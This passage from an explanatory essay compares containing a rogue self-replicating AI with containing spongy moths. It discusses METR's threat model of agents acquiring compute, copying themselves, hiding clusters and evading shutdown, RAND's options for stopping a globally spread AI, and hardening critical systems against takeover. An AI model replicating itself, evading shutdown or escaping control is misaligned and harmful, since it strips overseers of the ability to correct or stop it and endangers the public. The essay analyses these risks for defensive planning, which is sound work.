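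The plan, however, assumes that the AI will survive only temporarily. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting the restrictions before neutralizing the AI would put everyone back where they started. The only sure alternative would be to keep some or all of the restrictions indefinitely. Moth crews do something similar every year for about $10 million, but permanently restricting computer networks could cost far more.

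### Whether a few survivors would matter

The strongest objection to containment is that one surviving copy of a sufficiently capable AI might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Moth damage, by contrast, grows with the area the moth occupies, so halving the newly invaded area prevents roughly half of the additional damage.

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, considers AI agents that acquire money and computing power, copy themselves and evade shutdown. METR found no decisive barrier to agents doing this on a large scale, and thought competent agents could probably hide most of their computing clusters from the authorities. It was less sure that replication would be an important route to catastrophe, since an AI could do great harm without it.

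METR does not appear to have published a revised version. It later studied whether AI agents could start unauthorized deployments inside AI companies, which 80,000 Hours discusses in *Landmark new METR report*. Containment should be easier inside a company, because one organization controls the machines and can search them all.

AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy originally required stronger safeguards once a model could replicate autonomously. A 2024 revision made replication a checkpoint instead, and the 2026 version no longer lists it among the abilities that trigger those safeguards. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that does not hold up releases.

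*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) takes a much more alarming view, arguing that once an AI can replicate reliably, shutting down servers stops working as a defense and humans could lose control permanently. By contrast, Barnett argues that some self-copying systems might spread widely and still be far from able to cause large-scale harm, but that a catastrophically dangerous one could be extraordinarily difficult to shut down. Barnett therefore recommends preventing its creation.

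Technical options for stopping an AI that has already spread around the world look poor. In a 2025 study for RAND, Michael Vermeer considered three:

- **Specialized AI.** A "hunter/killer" AI would seek out and destroy the rogue one, while "digital vermin" would crowd it out by using up computing resources. Vermeer considers both speculative and warns that defenders could lose control of them too.
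- **Shutting down the internet.** This would disrupt essential services and probably fail to reach everything, because the network has so many alternative routes.
- **Electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions.** These would damage electronics over large areas. Barnett points out that some data centers have shielding against them.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread globally. The digital vermin resemble the parasitic wasps that agencies release against the emerald ash borer, except that nobody has shown the vermin would work.

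Some writers think a hostile AI could remain at large without causing a catastrophe if critical systems were well protected. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on a different RAND paper, considers protection strong enough to stop even a superintelligent AI from doing harm. Defenders would protect the most valuable targets instead of searching for every copy, much as foresters spray valuable stands inside the moth's main infestation.

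The disagreement is largely about how likely a single survivor is to cause a catastrophe. The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year, assuming that survivors act independently and are all equally likely to cause one.

| Yearly chance per survivor | 1,000 survivors | 100 survivors | 10 survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | nearly 100% | 63% | 10% |
| 20% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 89% |

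Reducing the population by 90 percent reduces the danger by about 90 percent if the copies are weak, but barely reduces it if they are highly capable. Copies of the same model are also likely to share abilities and plans, so they may succeed or fail together, which would make their number matter even less than the table suggests.

Two of Gruetzemacher's scenarios call for different responses on this basis. In one, a swarm of modestly capable agents has spread across cloud servers and household devices and is very hard to eradicate. This scenario is most like the spongy moth invasion, and holding down the number of agents could prevent much of the harm even if the swarm never disappears.

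The other is a highly capable AI that has just escaped and still depends on a few identifiable machines. Defenders should try to eradicate it immediately, before it has backups, and accept large losses to do so. Slowing its spread would mainly give them a little more time to eradicate it.
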